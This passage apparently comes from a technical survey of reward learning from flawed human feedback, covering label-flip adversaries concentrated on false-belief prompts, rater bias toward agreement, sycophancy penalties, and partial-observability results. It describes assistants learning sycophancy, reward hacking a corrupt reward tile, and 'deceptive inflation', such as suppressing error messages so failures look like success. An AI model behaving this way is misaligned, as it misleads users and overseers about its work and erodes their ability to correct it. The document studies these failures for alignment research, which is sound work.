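A better algorithm cannot avoid this, because Di and colleagues proved that for every algorithm there is some problem on which regret is at least of the order of (d√T + dC)/κ, provided T is large enough and C is at most T/d. So if the share of flips is constant, even well below 1/d, worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. The positive results, such as the bound in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022), guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T only if total corruption does too. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) sets no corruption budget and notes that regret guarantees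 of this kind then become vacuous.

These are worst-case results. Random misclicks at a steady rate of 3.2% do little harm, because they shrink preferences without reversing them. But a developer who relies on the adversarial guarantee to avoid asking how raters err cannot also assume that the errors are harmless.

### A small share of the data, a large share of one group

An overall budget also does not limit how many of the errors fall on any one kind of prompt. In the running example, false-belief prompts make up a tenth of the data. An adversary who reverses 32% of the labels on these prompts, always from correcting to agreeing, alters only 3.2% of the dataset. The share of labels on false-belief prompts that favour correcting falls from 80% to 48%, and the score gap shifts from 1.386 in favour of correcting to 0.080 in favour of agreeing.

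At β = 5, the trained policy then agrees with the false belief in 39% of these prompts, compared with 30% for the base policy and 4.6% for a policy trained with random flips at the same rate. At β = 50, the trained policy agrees in 96%. Best-of-N with N = 7 agrees in 92%, because it now returns an agreeing answer whenever any of the seven draws agrees.

For the reward model to rank the agreeing answer higher, its estimate of the score gap has to be off by at least 1.386 on a tenth of the data, which can add as little as 0.1 × 1.386² = 0.19 to the average squared error. To rule out this reversal, a guarantee has to keep the average below 0.19. In the theorem of Bukharin and colleagues, even with the most favourable constants, the term for outliers is at least 256 times their share of the data, or 8.2 for a share of 3.2%. For that term to fall below 0.19, outliers would have to make up less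 than 0.075% of the data.

Trimming and outlier detection may not help either. Both reduce the influence of labels that contradict the fitted model, and once most labels in the group favour agreement, the contradicting labels are the true ones. A reward model could still learn to reward accuracy from other prompts and apply this to prompts that contain false beliefs. But if agreement with a false belief is a separate feature, only the few comparisons that involve it provide evidence about it, and the adversary can concentrate its errors there.

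### Budgets for each group, and better coverage

Defenders of the budget approach can reply that the limit should apply within each group of prompts. If an adversary could flip at most 3.2% of the labels on false-belief prompts, 76.8% of those labels would still favour the correction, and at β = 5 the policy would agree with the false belief in only 0.11% of cases. Nika and colleagues make a related assumption about time steps, requiring the data from each step of a task to satisfy the limit ε as well.

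This guarantee is much stronger, but the developer has to know which groups matter and justify a limit for each. Learning each group separately also takes more data. With ten groups, training a separate reward model for each takes about ten times as many comparisons in total if every model is to be as accurate as one pooled model.

A group budget helps only if it is small. If the realistic limit on corrupted labels for false-belief prompts is 32%, an observed preference of 48% for the correction is compatible with any true preference from 16% to 80%. To find out which answer informed raters would prefer, the developer would need trusted labels from a source assumed to be uncorrupted, such as an expert with unlimited time.

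Ni and Lai's α can be used to protect badly served cases without naming groups in advance. Protecting the worst tenth of episodes multiplies the ordinary learning term by about 3.2. It multiplies the corruption term by 10, because all the flips might affect that tenth. But the worst tenth is defined by lowest reward, so it may not include false-belief prompts if other prompts get lower rewards.

Better coverage of a small group of prompts makes it harder to concentrate errors there. Suppose the developer keeps the dataset the same size but raises the share of false-belief prompts from 10% to 50%, leaving fewer comparisons on everything else. An adversary who can still alter only 3.2% of all labels can now flip at most 6.4% of those on false-belief prompts, and at β = 5 the policy agrees with the false belief in 0.25% of them. This works against a saboteur who controls a fixed number of labels,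 but not against errors that come from the raters' own liking for agreement. In that case the added false-belief comparisons are as likely to be wrong as the old ones, so the flip rate in the group stays at 32% and the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset rises from 3.2% to 16%.

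## Raters with a fixed preference for agreement

A corruption budget limits how many labels are wrong but doesn't specify why, so guarantees based on it have to cover the worst case. Shapira and colleagues instead assume that the errors come from raters' preference for answers that endorse whatever belief the user has expressed, and that this preference stays the same however training changes the policy. These assumptions are enough to predict whether training will make a model more or less sycophantic.

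The formal model classifies an answer as agreeing (A = 1) if it endorses the user's belief and correcting (A = 0) if it does not, whether or not the user is right. A policy's sycophancy is the probability that it agrees, averaged over prompts that express a false belief. This definition leaves out ordinary ignorance, which can lead a language model to answer wrongly even when the user has expressed no view.

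### How training changes the rate of agreement

Penalised training weights each answer's base probability by exp(β × score). Shapira and colleagues derive from this an exact formula for the effect on agreement:

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(β × score)) / average of exp(β × score)

The covariance and the average are both computed over answers from the base policy. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers tend to get larger weights than correcting ones. The same formula holds for any other measurable feature of an answer, such as its length.

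Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. Let p be the base policy's agreement rate, m₁ the average of exp(β × score) among agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average among correcting answers. Then

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

The direction of the change depends only on which of m₁ and m₀ is larger. Its size also depends on p(1 − p), which is close to zero if the base policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy that is sure of the facts, whatever the user believes, hardly changes, but this is true only when β is moderate. If agreeing answers score 0.08 higher than correcting ones, a base policy that agrees 1% of the time will agree 1.5% of the time after training at β = 5, but 36% of the time at β = 50.

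When β is small, exp(β × score) is roughly 1 + β × score, and the change is roughly

β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

The difference in brackets is the *mean reward gap*. If it is positive on a prompt, training increases agreement on that prompt for every β up to some limit. The theorem does not give the limit, which may be very low.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule. If no two answers tie, it changes the agreement rate by N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of base-policy answers that score no higher than a given answer. As N or β grows, the highest-scoring answers increasingly determine the agreement rate.

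### From the raters' lean to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from the raters' choices, and in particular from *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. Shapira and colleagues summarise these choices in a bias statistic:

B = average over mixed pairs of log(P(rater prefers the agreeing answer) / P(rater prefers the correcting answer))

Under Bradley–Terry, each of these log-odds equals the difference between the two answers' scores. If the raters' choices fit Bradley–Terry and the reward model has learned them perfectly, B equals the mean reward gap. This result is for unlimited comparisons, so collecting more from the same raters cannot remove the gap.

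Balancing the dataset between opposing views does not help either. The lean is towards whichever side the user has taken, so B can be positive both for prompts that deny climate change and for prompts that exaggerate it.

In the running example, if the raters' liking for agreement reverses 40% of their choices for the correcting answer, the share of choices for that answer falls from 80% to 48%. A common human tendency is therefore enough to produce the same labels as the adversary in the previous section. The statistic B is log(0.52/0.48) = 0.080, and training at β = 5 again raises the agreement rate from 30% to 39%. The low-β approximation gives 38.4%.

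The outcome is very sensitive to how many choices the raters' lean sways:

| Choices for the correction that are swayed | Observed preference for the correction | Agreement after training at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 64% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 56% | 11% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 30% |
| 40% | 48% | 39% |
| 50% | 40% | 76% |

Below 37.5%, the raters' preference for agreement makes training less effective, but training still reduces agreement, and a higher β reduces it further. Above 37.5%, a higher β makes the policy more sycophantic.

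Real choices may not fit Bradley–Terry, especially when developers pool raters with different tastes. For this case, Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean reward gap is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and the true and predicted probabilities on those pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ. If these probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, a B of 0.080 guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below 1.3 percentage points. Larger errors can reverse the gap's sign. In one constructed example with four possible answers, B is 0.316, but the fitted reward model scores the correcting answers 0.066 higher.

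### Why a majority is not enough

Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean reward gap need not favour agreement, even if raters choose the agreeing answer almost every time. Log-odds have no lower limit, so a few cases where raters strongly reject the agreeing answer can outweigh many where they prefer it by a smaller margin.

Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that raters prefer the correcting answer 99% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of their comparisons with correcting answers. But B is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095, so correcting answers score higher on average.

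Training can still increase agreement here when B is negative. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, weak training lowers that rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. Once β passes about 0.1, the rate is above 30% and rising, and it reaches 75% at β = 5. Training removes the fawning answers first, which leaves the agreeing answers that raters prefer to a correction.

Rare answers with very high scores can also reverse the effect as β increases. In a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer scores 1. Most correcting answers score 0, but a few score much higher, perhaps because they are unusually clear and gracious. If one correcting answer in a hundred scores 3 and the base policy agrees 30% of the time, agreement rises to 49% at β = 1 and then falls to 0.2% at β = 5.

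If the two kinds of answer are swapped, so that one agreeing answer in a hundred is exceptionally charming, agreement falls to 16% at β = 1 but rises to 99% at β = 5. A developer who tested only the lightly trained policy, at β = 1, would think the ratings had fixed the problem.

Comparing m₁ and m₀ at the β the developer plans to use is therefore safer than relying on the mean reward gap. But a sample can easily miss rare answers. If one answer in a hundred is of a certain kind, a sample of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none of that kind.

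### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer, for example by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and tentatively guessing that it does. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers when told to support the user and 64 correcting answers when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

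On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user's error than to answers that corrected it. The share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

They then tested whether the reward gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different model, which was not told to agree or correct. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. Across all prompts, a version of that model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed more often than the version before such training.

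This supports the claim that the reward gap affects behaviour, but whether raters' preferences produce the gap remains untested, because no person compared these answers. The reward models were trained on human comparisons but may have learned them imperfectly. The instructions may also have affected more than agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have preferred the encouraging style of the agreeing answers, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also do not contain a false belief. One asks for the model's favourite colour, and one of the listed templates has the user suggest the correct answer.

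In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them more recent, in a way that avoids some of these problems. They kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the right answer its highest score, then added a user's guess to the prompt. When the guess was wrong, the reward models preferred it 24–63% of the time. Not all of this is a preference for agreement, since adding even a right guess seems to have made the oldest reward model less accurate. With a right guess in the prompt, it preferred the right answer only 60% of the time, although it had picked that answer for every one of these questions before.

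Policies may also agree with users for reasons unrelated to ratings. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that language models also revise their answers toward claims from sources other than the user, especially those the prompt presents as reliable. When the user and an outside source gave different wrong answers, the models chose the outside source's more often. This suggests that they treat a user's belief partly as evidence. In the framework of Shapira and colleagues, such deference can already be part of the base policy's 30%, and the raters' lean determines how much training adds or removes.

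### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and pick the answer that matches it. The second reason should matter most when raters judge answers to their own prompts, because the belief in the prompt is then usually theirs. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings from people who did not write the prompts.

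The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits the conjecture, since it added a reward signal based on users' ratings of answers to their own prompts. OpenAI later wrote that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so we can't tell from this case how much the users' ratings contributed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured raters' preference for agreement in existing datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from paid raters in five countries, the difference was 1.5 points. Both figures include agreement with true claims.

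This is only weak support for the conjecture, because raters also wrote many of the prompts in Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that each conversation had two to four turns and that the rater wrote every prompt after the first. The two datasets also differ in their topics, their raters and how developers generated the answers. A better test would use only Community Alignment and compare raters' choices on prompts they wrote with their choices on prompts they were given.

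If the conjecture is right, even a modest effect could matter. In the running example, if using independent raters reduced the share of swayed choices from 40% to 30%, agreement after training would fall from 39% to 11%, even though some of the lean would remain. But independent raters have to guess what the user wanted.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

If developers cannot get better ratings, they can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change that keeps training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. They choose the policy with the lowest KL divergence from the ordinarily trained policy, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy on a given prompt.

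One part of this KL divergence measures how much probability moves between the agreeing and the correcting answers, and the other measures changes within each group. The limit on agreement concerns only the first part, so the closest policy leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. It multiplies the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

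Subtracting a constant λ from the score of every agreeing answer has this effect, with a factor of exp(−βλ). Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreeing by m₁/m₀. To cancel that, exp(βλ) must equal m₁/m₀, which gives

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training does not increase agreement and λ is zero. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ for all false-belief prompts. This version keeps the average agreement rate from rising, although the rate may still rise on some prompts.

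In the running example, λ is 0.080 and the agreement rate returns to 30%, still far above the 0.04% that training on unswayed ratings would produce. To reach 0.04%, the penalty would have to be 1.466, which is 0.080 to cancel the learned preference for agreement plus 1.386 to restore the true preference for the correction. The developer can learn the second number only from trusted labels, not from the swayed comparisons.

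The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user's belief is false, so the developer must also know which beliefs are false. Suppose a developer cannot tell and penalises all agreement by 1.466. In some prompts the user's belief is true, the base policy agrees 70% of the time, and unswayed raters would prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time. If 40% of the choices against agreement are swayed, as before, the trained policy at β = 5 contradicts the user's true belief in 3% of these prompts, compared with 0.04% with unswayed ratings and no penalty.

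Fein and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to remove agreement from their reward models. They found a single direction in each model's internal activations that represented agreement with the user, and deleted it. They could not reduce agreement with wrong guesses without also reducing agreement with right ones or making other sacrifices.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had more success with a penalty. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic answers, and subtracted its output from the reward. They tested this with feedback on 300 poems, each of which the user said they liked or disliked. As N increased in best-of-N, the feedback matched the user's opinion more closely with the original reward and less closely with the penalty.

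This task was easier because liking a poem is not a false belief, so the penalty did not have to distinguish true beliefs from false ones. The optimisation was also mild, since N went up to 32, which allows a KL divergence of at most 2.5. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle.

The detector's mistakes do more harm under stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues point out that an answer can endorse a belief through selective framing, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality. Suppose a detector misses 5% of the base policy's agreeing answers, and raters like these as much as the ones it catches. With a penalty of 1.466 on each agreeing answer it catches, the policy at β = 5 agrees with the false belief in 3.1% of prompts, and the detector misses 99% of those answers. At β = 50, the policy agrees in 54% of prompts, and the detector misses virtually all of the agreeing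 answers.

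## Raters who see only part of what the model did

Raters can have the right goals and still reward bad behaviour because they cannot see everything the model did. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands and then show the user a short report, and a chatbot may draw on web pages that the user never opens. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a consistent, well-meaning rater who has to infer from partial evidence what the system did.

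### Judging from observations

In their model, the system moves through a sequence of *states*, such as the condition of a user's computer after each command. Every state has a reward, and the *return* G of a sequence is the sum of its rewards. The system sees the states, but the rater sees only an *observation* of each one, such as a line in a log. Different states can produce the same observation.

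From the observations o, the rater forms a belief about which sequence of states s lies behind them. Lang and colleagues collect these probabilities in a *belief matrix* M, which has a row for every possible sequence of observations and a column for every possible sequence of states. Each row adds up to 1. Multiplying the matrix by the true returns gives the return that the rater expects:

expected return given o = sum over all s of M(o, s) × G(s)

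The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these expected returns as the scores. The main results hold for any probabilities the rater assigns, even unreasonable ones.

Ordinary RLHF treats the choices as judgments of what really happened. If each state always produces the same observation and comparisons are unlimited, the reward model learns G_obs, the return that the rater expects after seeing a sequence's observations. Training then maximises

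J_obs(policy) = average of G_obs over the sequences that the policy produces

The right objective would be J, the same average for the true return G, because J_obs measures only how good the policy's behaviour looks. DPO has the same problem. Lang and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, so their results describe the direction in which training pushes the policy, but not how far it moves.

Ignorance alone can produce the same labels as a liking for agreement. In the running example, suppose that raters cannot tell whether the user's belief is true. The correcting answer deserves a score 1.386 higher than the agreeing answer if the belief is false, and 1.386 lower if it is true. A rater who puts the chance that the belief is false at 47% expects the agreeing answer to be slightly better and picks the correction 48% of the time. At β = 5, the trained policy then agrees with the false belief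 in 39% of prompts, the same share as when a liking for agreement switched 40% of the choices that would have gone to the correction. But ignorance is simpler to remedy, because if a reliable source raises the rater's estimate from 47% to 75%, the trained policy agrees with the false belief in only 1.3% of prompts.

### When silence looks better than failure

Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant that installs software. It has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the user loses a further h points, because a hidden failure is worse than a visible one.

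The rater reads only the log. A visible failure brings the total to −4. If the log ends after the driver, the assistant may never have tried to install CUDA, which leaves the total at 1, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the errors, for a total of −4 − h. A rater who gives the hidden failure a probability of q expects a return of

1 − q(5 + h)

This is higher than −4 whenever q is below 5/(5 + h). With h = 1, the threshold is 5/6. Even a rater who is 80% sure that a silent log hides a failure therefore prefers that log to a visible error message, expecting −3.8 rather than −4.

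Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, h is 1 and the rater's suspicion q is 50%. Installing CUDA with visible errors has an average return of 3.5, both true and apparent. Suppressing the errors lowers the true average to 3.0 but raises the apparent one to 4.5, so training leads the model to suppress them.

Once the policy always does this, every silent log comes from a failure, and the rater's 50% estimate is wrong. A rater who knew the new policy would value a silent log at −5 and see that the policy is worth only 3.0. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J whenever the rater knows the policy and reasons perfectly about its behaviour. They call this case unrealistic, since the rater's belief would have to keep up with every change that training makes to the policy.

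Choosing differently does not always help either. In another example from the paper, the best action usually leads to an outcome that looks the same as a mediocre one, but occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. The mediocre action always leads to one of the two outcomes that look alike. Whatever labels raters give, the reward model has to score those two outcomes equally, so training never singles out the best action.

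### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G, or zero if it does not. Lang and colleagues average each error over the sequences a policy produces. They use these averages to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to a reference policy.

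A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. Suppressing error messages is an example. In the case above, it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

*Overjustification* means that a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return J. The policy gives up too much return to give the rater a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long weekly meeting on last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough and the rest could have gone to planning.

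Their central theorem again assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that maximises J_obs but not J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that maximises J but not J_obs.

The proof uses the fact that, for every sequence, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy's sequences, this difference equals J_obs − J. The policy that maximises J_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so its average difference must be larger. It must therefore have a higher average overestimation error, which together with its higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or a lower average underestimation error, which together with its lower J is overjustification.

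*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality, in which the difference between the errors must grow by at least as much as the true return falls. In the CUDA example, the difference grows by 1.5 and the true return falls by 0.5.

This proof doesn't depend on where the misjudgments come from, so it also applies to a rater who sees everything but overrates flattery. The theorem therefore sorts failures into kinds but doesn't estimate how likely or severe they are.

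Misjudging a policy does not always lead training to a bad choice. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the chosen action is worse than it looks but still the best one available. They also construct a case in which the chosen action is better than it looks, but training passes over an even better action because it resembles a terrible one.

### If the developer knows the rater's belief

A developer who knew the belief matrix could treat the rater's choices as judgments of what the rater believed had happened, and look for returns that explain them. Lang and colleagues work out how much the developer would learn this way.

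With unlimited comparisons, the choices determine the rater's expected returns up to a constant. Two candidates for the true return therefore fit the choices equally well if, apart from a constant, the rater's belief averages their difference to zero for every sequence of observations. The difference must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, because true returns are. The set of all such differences is the *ambiguity*:

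ambiguity = ker M ∩ im Γ

Here ker M contains every change in returns that the belief matrix averages to zero. The matrix Γ sums state rewards into returns, and im Γ contains every return function it can produce. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the choices determine the true return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Otherwise, no amount of this kind of feedback can determine the true return even up to a constant.

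In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains even if the learner knows the rater's belief exactly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the learner can infer only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values from the rater's choices. If the rater considers both outcomes equally likely, adding 100 points to success with suppression and subtracting 100 from success without it would change none of those choices. A learner that settled on the altered values would suppress error messages.

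The ambiguity disappears in a similar task, in which the assistant has installed Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical computing. By default, a successful installation leaves no message in the log, so the rater can't tell it from skipping NumPy. With a verbose setting, a successful installation produces a long log that the user would rather not see. All logs except the silent ones are unambiguous, and together they determine the value of skipping NumPy. The learner can then work out the value of a quiet success from the rater's average for silent logs.

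Lang and colleagues tested both tasks with a simulated rater, giving the learner the exact choice probabilities for all pairs of sequences:

| Package and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | installs, hides errors | installs, hides errors | installs, shows errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | installs, shows errors | skips it | skips it |
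| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | skips it | installs quietly | installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | installs with verbose log | installs quietly | installs quietly |

Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the belief-aware version found it in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute its success on the CUDA task to luck, because the ambiguity remained. In a further example, even when the belief is known, some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than maximising J_obs does.

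Noise in what the rater sees does less harm than a blind spot. Lang and colleagues prove that there is no ambiguity if the observations are randomly distorted versions of the states, the matrix of distortion probabilities is invertible, and the rater applies Bayes' rule without ruling out any sequence in advance. Unlimited data can then undo the noise, as it can with random flips. But if some sequences always look identical, the belief matrix must average some differences in return to zero. The ambiguity then vanishes only if no set of state rewards can produce those differences, as in the NumPy task.

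In practice a developer could only estimate the belief matrix. For cases without ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error of size ρ in the estimate leads to an error in the inferred return, relative to the size of the true return, of at most

ρ × XY(12XY² + 1)

Y is the largest factor by which the belief matrix can scale a change in returns, and 1/√X is the smallest, counting only changes that state rewards can produce. For a rater who sees everything, X and Y are both 1 and the bound is 13ρ. If some change in returns shifts the rater's expectations by only a tenth as much, X is 100, and with Y still at 1 the bound rises to about 120,000ρ. This is a worst case, but it means the guarantee is of little use when a task is close to ambiguous.

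### Beliefs about features

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a complex system. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore describe the rater's belief as a list of features, such as simplicity or a security flaw, and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. The return is a weighted sum of the features that are actually present. This version also covers a rater who sees everything but lacks the skill to judge it, such as one who reads a whole mathematical proof without noticing that it is wrong.

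The developer can recover the true return if the rater perceives combinations of features varied enough that adding, subtracting and scaling them can produce every combination that can really occur.

Suppose a rater sees four pieces of code and notices no security flaws, although one piece contains one. The feedback then contains no information about flaws, so a return function that rewards flaws fits it as well as one that penalises them. A fifth piece, in which the rater spots a flaw, removes the ambiguity. The rater still misjudges the earlier piece, but this does no harm as long as the developer knows about the mistake.

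Lang and Forré also prove that the developer's model of the rater need not be exact. A more general model is enough if it can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the exact model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. But a more general model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the exact one. They propose building the general model from the internal features of large AI models but report no experiments. Li and colleagues object that belief models specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks in free-form language.

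### Beliefs about what the system can do

A rater who has seen everything the system did may still misjudge what it would do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues give an example in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), where a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. If a video shows the car driving the cliff road perfectly, a rater who trusts its skill will prefer that road. But if the trained car can't drive that well again, it may go over the edge.

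In their model, the rater imagines a policy that reflects the system's abilities and values each action by what would follow if the system took it and then kept to that policy. The ideal belief is one whose labels lead to the best policy that training on the available pairs can produce. Suppose that the rater's value for one action in one state differs from the ideal value by δ. The trained policy's return then falls short of the best achievable return by at most

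δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one's. With γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 100δ. The rater's mistake can change the policy's action only in that one state, where the new action is worse by at most δ, and the discounted number of visits to any state cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

The theorem assumes that single steps are compared without noise, and that the policy learns a separate action for each state and matches every label. Dandekar and colleagues also derive a bound for noisy comparisons, but neither result covers language models, where training on one situation also changes behaviour in others.

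They tested the idea with a simulated agent on a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs, varying how often the agent moved at random and how often the rater thought it did. When the agent never moved at random, its return was 7.92 with a rater who knew this but only 1.71 with a rater who assumed 30% of its moves were random. When half of its moves were random, its return was −7.36 with an accurate rater and −8.45 with one who assumed none were. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was 10% random moves, where the return was 3.11 with a rater who assumed no random moves and 1.47 with an accurate one.

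They also tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. One group of participants first watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of driving clips, each with a faster and a more cautious drive, both legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis included 46 from each group.

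Participants who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we draw one person from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crashes is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from participants who had seen no video. The analysis counted only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels may differ. Dandekar and colleagues did not train a system on these choices.

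They recommend showing raters typical examples of the current policy's behaviour before asking for comparisons. They add that the sample must be representative, because a developer could manipulate the labels by hiding the policy's failures.

### What the model leaves out

Raters can also fail to foresee how a system's advice will work out for them. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, because in Lang and colleagues' model everything of value happens during the interaction. The rater in that model has no changing internal state, such as a mood, and correctly averages over every possibility. Lang and colleagues think it is optimistic to assume that raters choose consistently, and they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

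The most important restriction for language models is that observations depend only on the state of the world. Under this restriction, the assistant can hide an error message but cannot tell the rater that the installation went well. Lang and colleagues explicitly set aside such cases, including an AI system that manages a user's savings and falsely assures the user that the savings are growing. But the answers that raters judge consist largely of claims about the world. In the false-belief example, the rater's 47% would have to stay the same however persuasive the answer was.

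Other models relax this restriction. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), what the human sees can depend on the AI system's actions as well as on the state. Lang and Forré do not specify where the observations come from. But to correct the feedback in these models, a developer would need to know what the rater would believe after any message the system might send, including messages it learns to send only during training.

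## Feedback that the trained system can influence

A convincing answer from a language model can change a rater's mind about the facts, and a warm one can make the rater more generous. The errors in the labels may then depend on what training has taught the model to write. Formal models that assume a fixed bias or a fixed belief matrix don't allow for this.

Theorists first studied this kind of corruption in robots and game-playing programs that could interfere with their own reward signal. Some of their results apply directly to raters, but others rest on assumptions that fit faulty sensors and not persuasive arguments.

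### Rewards that are wrong in some places

Everitt and colleagues start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each. They add a *corruption function* C, which turns the true reward of a state into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward in state s = C(s, true reward in s)

In an uncorrupted state, C changes nothing. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward, whatever the true reward is. They call the model a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*.

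C stays the same throughout training, but the agent's choices determine how much corruption it encounters. A corruption budget of 4% limits an adversary to altering 4% of the labels, whereas if 4% of the states are corrupt, an agent that settles in one of them receives only corrupt reward. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent almost all its time on that tile.

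### Why a learner needs assumptions

If any true rewards and any corruption function are possible, no learner can do well in every case. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. A learner therefore behaves identically in both worlds.

Suppose a learner earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world. It then earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original world, so that the highest possible total in the mirror world is t − m. The learner's regret is

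- in the original world, M − G
- in the mirror world, (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. In the original world, M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy. Picking the world where M − m is largest shows that every learner's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy can have. Everitt and colleagues call this a *no-free-lunch theorem*.

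The robot therefore can't conclude from its rewards alone that the shower reward is corrupt, because the shower reward could be right and the reward for baking cakes corrupt. Similarly, if raters keep choosing answers that agree with the user, we can't tell from their labels alone whether the raters are being swayed or agreement really is better.

### Safe states and random choice

Everitt and colleagues then limit the corruption by assuming that the designers know of some *safe* states, where the reward is always right, and that at most q of the remaining, *risky* states are corrupt. For a language model, the safe states might be prompts with trusted labels, such as arithmetic problems that a program can check.

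These limits are not enough for a learner that reasons about corruption in the obvious way. Everitt and colleagues consider a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. They make its task easy by assuming that it can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful, in that for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a reward below δ. The agent's regret per step can still approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states that is 0.99, as bad as for an agent that takes every reward at face value.

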